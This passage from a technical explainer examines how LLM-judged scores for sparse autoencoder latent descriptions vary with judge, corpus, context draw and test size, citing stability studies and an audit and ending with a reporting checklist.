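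For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70b described 100 latents and judged the descriptions. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in small models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues likewise found in 2023 that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

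A random network can still get high scores because it responds to the same token in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on a single word, and the explainer can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, but in the randomised ones it was lower and did not grow in this way, a difference that the fuzzing scores did not reflect.

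The random SAE scored only 0.55, so a typical score well above that suggests that the SAE learned some regularity during training. However, the results from random transformers show that this regularity may already be present in the text. Heap and colleagues argue that average description scores can't establish that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

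### Changing the judge

Paulo and colleagues gave the same descriptions to three judges.

| Judge | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |

Both medians fell to 0.70 with the smaller Llama, and they were also 0.70 when it wrote the descriptions and the larger Llama judged them. A drop of this size could therefore come from worse descriptions or a worse judge. Claude and the larger Llama had similar medians, but Claude's detection scores were more spread out. Two judges with similar medians may still disagree about individual latents.

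These judges date from 2024, and no published study seems to compare 2026 models on detection or fuzzing. The closest evidence is in *From Input to Output* (2026), which concerns an agent that describes both what activates a latent and what the latent does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the agent's hypotheses about 250 Gemma Scope latents, and GPT-5.6 Sol then scored them again without seeing the first results. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions about a latent's effect on output and 80.4% of those about its function.

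Those agreement figures are less impressive if most descriptions pass, because two judges that each passed 80% at random would agree 68% of the time. The scores also differ from detection and fuzzing scores, for which the correct answers come from recorded activations. Still, the figures suggest that replacing one capable judge with another can change the verdict on a noticeable share of latents.

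### How many contexts a score needs

Suppose a judge has a 0.75 chance of being right about each context, and half of the n contexts in the test are activating. The earlier formula for the standard error then simplifies to √(0.75 × 0.25 / n).

| Contexts in the test | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.56–0.94 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.63–0.87 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.67–0.83 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.69–0.81 |

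Small tests are especially misleading when researchers use them to pick out the best latents. If 250 latents all had a true score of 0.75 and each were tested on 20 contexts, the ten highest scores would average about 0.93 by luck alone. On a second test, the same ten latents would average about 0.75. With 200 contexts per latent, the ten highest scores would average about 0.82.

Average scores are much more stable than the scores of individual latents. If the errors are independent, the mean over all 250 latents has a standard error of only 0.006, even with 20 contexts per latent. An SAE can therefore have nearly the same average score in two runs while the ranking of its latents changes almost completely.

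### Repeating the test with one change

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026) measures how much scores change when researchers alter one part of the procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with 100 to 267 latents in each condition, and calculated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, a judge rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the matching texts activate the latent most strongly.

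Gemini Flash was always the judge. The researchers varied

- the corpus, using the Pile, the general web dataset C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- the draw, using five random sets of ten contexts from each latent's 100 strongest
- the explainer, using Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, using the original description or one of three paraphrases.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

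ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_within is the variance of the same latent's score across conditions. An ICC of 1 means every latent gets the same score each time. If the ICC is 0, a latent's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next. The study uses the convention that values below 0.50 are poor, those from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, and those from 0.75 to 0.90 good.

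| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Draw | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scores overall. The latents' detection scores stayed largely the same with a new explainer or a paraphrase, but not with new contexts. Fuzzing had poor stability in every condition. Simulation was stable across paraphrases (0.86 and 0.93), but its ICC across draws was about zero.

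The low values for detection across draws partly reflect the design of the test. It used at most ten activating and ten non-activating contexts per latent, and nearly all latents got similar scores. The mean was between 0.60 and 0.63 in every draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. When latents differ so little, even a little noise changes their order.

A larger test with a wider spread of scores should be more reliable. The interquartile range of Paulo and colleagues' detection scores implies a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the choice of test contexts were the only source of noise, scores with this spread would have an ICC of about 0.96 with 200 contexts per latent and 0.73 with 20. Changes to the description would lower both figures.

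All five draws came from the 100 strongest contexts, so the study measures instability only under top-activation sampling, not quantile sampling. Contexts from the whole activation range vary more, which could make scores less stable. But quantile sampling could also reveal real differences between latents, which would raise the ICC. No published study seems to have measured which effect is larger.

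Changing the corpus replaces all the contexts, so it includes whatever noise a new draw brings, and it can also change what the latent appears to mean. One Pythia latent got a description about bacterial species from the Pile and one about computer viruses from GitHub code. The difference may reflect a real property of the latent, and van der Ben and colleagues accept that some low values for corpus arise this way. But they point out that agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

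### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE architectures (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU). They estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the architecture and how much from each pipeline choice.

| Source of variance | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60% | 46% | 48% | 29% |
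| Draw | 20% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| Explainer | 11% | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Wording | 8% | 13% | 29% | 57% |
| Architecture | 1% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Together, the four pipeline choices account for more of the variance than architecture in every column, and the same holds for simulation and purity. The percentages add up to about 100 without any share for differences between latents, so they describe only the variance from these five sources. The comparison also favours the pipeline because it sets the sum of four sources against one. For detection on Apertus, architecture contributed more than either the explainer or the wording.

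In detection scoring on Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 and the other two 0.62, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. This is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that all architecture differences on Apertus were small. But in the explainer experiment, the BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62, apparently with the same corpus and explainer. The gap between architectures may therefore come from which latents the researchers sampled.

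The study gives strong reason not to compare SAE scores from papers that used different corpora, explainers or sampling methods. Its findings are less of a problem for comparisons that run every SAE through the same pipeline, because those choices then affect all the SAEs. Even then, scores from one corpus and one draw are weak evidence for preferring an architecture. The study used only one judge and one layer per model, and its variance estimates are approximate because it did not test every combination of choices.

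### Stable averages and changing rankings

To find out whether the same latents come out on top each time, van der Ben and colleagues compared the sets of k highest-scoring latents from two runs, A and B. The Jaccard index is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They divided this by the value expected from random selection, k/(2N − k) for N latents, and called the result the lift. A lift of 1 means the overlap is no better than chance.

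For detection on Pythia with k = 10, changing only the wording gave a lift of 43, which corresponds to nine shared latents out of ten given the numbers of latents in these experiments. Changing the draw gave a lift of 2.1, or fewer than one shared latent. On Apertus, the lift across draws was 0.99. For fuzzing on Pythia, about three of the top ten latents stayed in the top ten when the wording changed, and about two did when the draw changed.

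Some of the turnover comes from ties. With ten contexts of each kind and yes-or-no answers, detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so many latents can tie for the last places in the top ten. A larger test would separate them better.

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the same draws, so the evaluation would have looked stable to anyone who checked only the average. This matters most to researchers who choose individual latents for steering or closer study, because they rely on the ranking rather than the average.

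The average simulation scores, however, were not stable across draws. On Pythia they ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, far too much for chance variation over more than 200 latents. The draws also ranked in the same order on both models, with the third draw scoring highest and the fifth lowest. Something shared by all the latents must have differed between draws, perhaps which positions were randomly selected from each latent's ranked list. The study's figures for simulation and purity across draws may therefore exaggerate how unstable these scores normally are. Detection and fuzzing scores show no such pattern.

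Comparing descriptions does not reveal this kind of instability. For one Pythia latent, the explainer wrote nearly the same description of algebraic equations in all five draws. The simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

### Why fuzzing did so badly

Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone, but fuzzing had the highest correlation with human ratings (0.69) in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. Both can be correct because the two studies ran different versions of the test.

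In the newer study, the average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, close to what random descriptions score. According to the method description, the wrong marks were placed within activating text, as in EleutherAI's 2024 post, where judges often accepted wrong marks. The printed prompt also contains no solved examples. A test on which nearly every latent scores close to chance can't rank latents consistently, because the real differences between their scores are so small.

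Paulo and colleagues used an easier version, probably with the wrong marks in unrelated text, and their scores were higher and more widely spread.

A standard result in measurement theory supports this explanation. A test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, which is the correlation between two independent runs of the test. A correlation of 0.69 therefore requires a reliability of at least 0.69², or 0.48. With only 81 descriptions in the sample, the minimum could be as low as 0.3. Seven of the eight ICC values for fuzzing in the newer study are 0.3 or lower, so the version of fuzzing that Paulo and colleagues compared with human ratings was probably more reliable.

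The advice not to use fuzzing alone is sound for the harder version of fuzzing with a weak judge, but it mostly doesn't apply to the default test in delphi. To tell which case applies, a researcher can compare the average fuzzing score with the score for shuffled descriptions. If the average is barely higher, differences between latents are mostly noise.

### An audit of 50 descriptions

A stable score may not reflect faults that a careful reader would notice. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined delphi's descriptions of the first 50 latents in a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A description passed if it covered most activations, was short, held up on edge cases, had clear boundaries and mentioned any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 descriptions, 19 (38%) failed at least one criterion.

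| Main fault | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Too narrow or too broad | 7 |
| Described the input when the latent is better explained by its effect on output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

With only 50 latents, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 25% to 52%. The rate also depends on the criteria, and falls to 18% (nine descriptions) if poor readability and missing output effects don't count as faults. One factually wrong description mentions "short substrings" for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u".

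The researchers also asked interpretability experts to describe latents using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering. On the 27 latents with descriptions from every method, the experts' descriptions averaged 58.0% on detection and 58.9% on fuzzing, compared with 85.1% and 78.8% for Delphi's. The explainer and judge were both Claude Haiku 4.5.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the experts lost points because their descriptions were accurate. The experts accounted for weaker activations, which are often noisy, and the judge had trouble applying the resulting qualifications. For one latent, delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

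A judge that applied the longer description correctly would still accept every context with "so far", and the two added phrases are too rare in random text to lower specificity much. The 38-point drop is therefore hard to explain except by how the judge handled the wording.

The researchers take the overall result as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE limits how high any description can score. That may be true of some latents, but in this example the judge seems to limit the score. Descriptions written by people do not always score badly. In Paulo and colleagues' study, human descriptions of 100 latents had a median detection score of 0.74, the same as those from Llama 3.1 70b.

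### Reading a low score

A low score may come from a bad description, a weak judge, too few test contexts or the latent itself. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, latents that fired mainly on one token were easier to describe. The best of the three descriptions averaged 92% for latents where a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation, and 77% for latents where no token accounted for as much as a tenth, though each group had only five latents.

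Other latents, like the one in Pythia that promotes "her" and "she", are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found another in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation. Its detection score is 0.6, but by the estimate above, about one random description in six would score that high, so the score is very weak evidence that the latent has a clear role.

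For such latents, Paulo and colleagues propose describing the effect. They add the latent's direction to the model's activations on ten prompts and show the explainer which next tokens become more probable. To score the resulting description z, they generate text with and without the intervention and calculate

S = mean of [log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

where p is the probability that a separate language model assigns to the description after reading the text. A positive score means that the altered text makes the description more likely. The researchers compare latents only at the same strength of intervention, because a strong enough push can force any model to repeat a few words and make a meaningless latent look easy to describe.

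Latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. The relationship was weak and nearly absent in some layers, so a low fuzzing score is a reason to check whether a latent has an effect, but not evidence that it does. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they examined are better described by their output. Even these latents can have input descriptions that score well. For one of them, a description of the input scored 85.5% on detection, while an expert's statement that the latent anticipates words related to applications scored 55%.

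Before discarding a low-scoring latent, a researcher can rescore its description on new contexts and list the tokens the latent makes more probable.

### What to report with a score

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting differences between SAEs. They treat an ICC below 0.50 or a lift below 2 as a warning, and they regard passing both thresholds as a minimum requirement, not proof that the scores are valid. Researchers can limit the extra scoring by running this check on a subset of latents.

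The first five rows of the table are the study's reporting checklist. The other rows are additions based on differences between published tests. The checklist does not include the judge, probably because the study used only one.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Activating contexts | Number and method of selection |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, or a statement that there was only one |
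| Explainer | Model and version |
| Stability | ICC, top-k lift or both |
| Sampling range | Part of the activation range used, separately for the explainer and the test |
| Non-activating examples | Number and type, such as random text, similar text or contexts with the same token |
| Wrong marks in fuzzing | Whether they are in activating or non-activating text |
| Judge | Model, version and prompt |
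| Statistic | Balanced accuracy, AUROC or F1, with sensitivity and specificity |
| Baseline | Score of shuffled descriptions on the same test |
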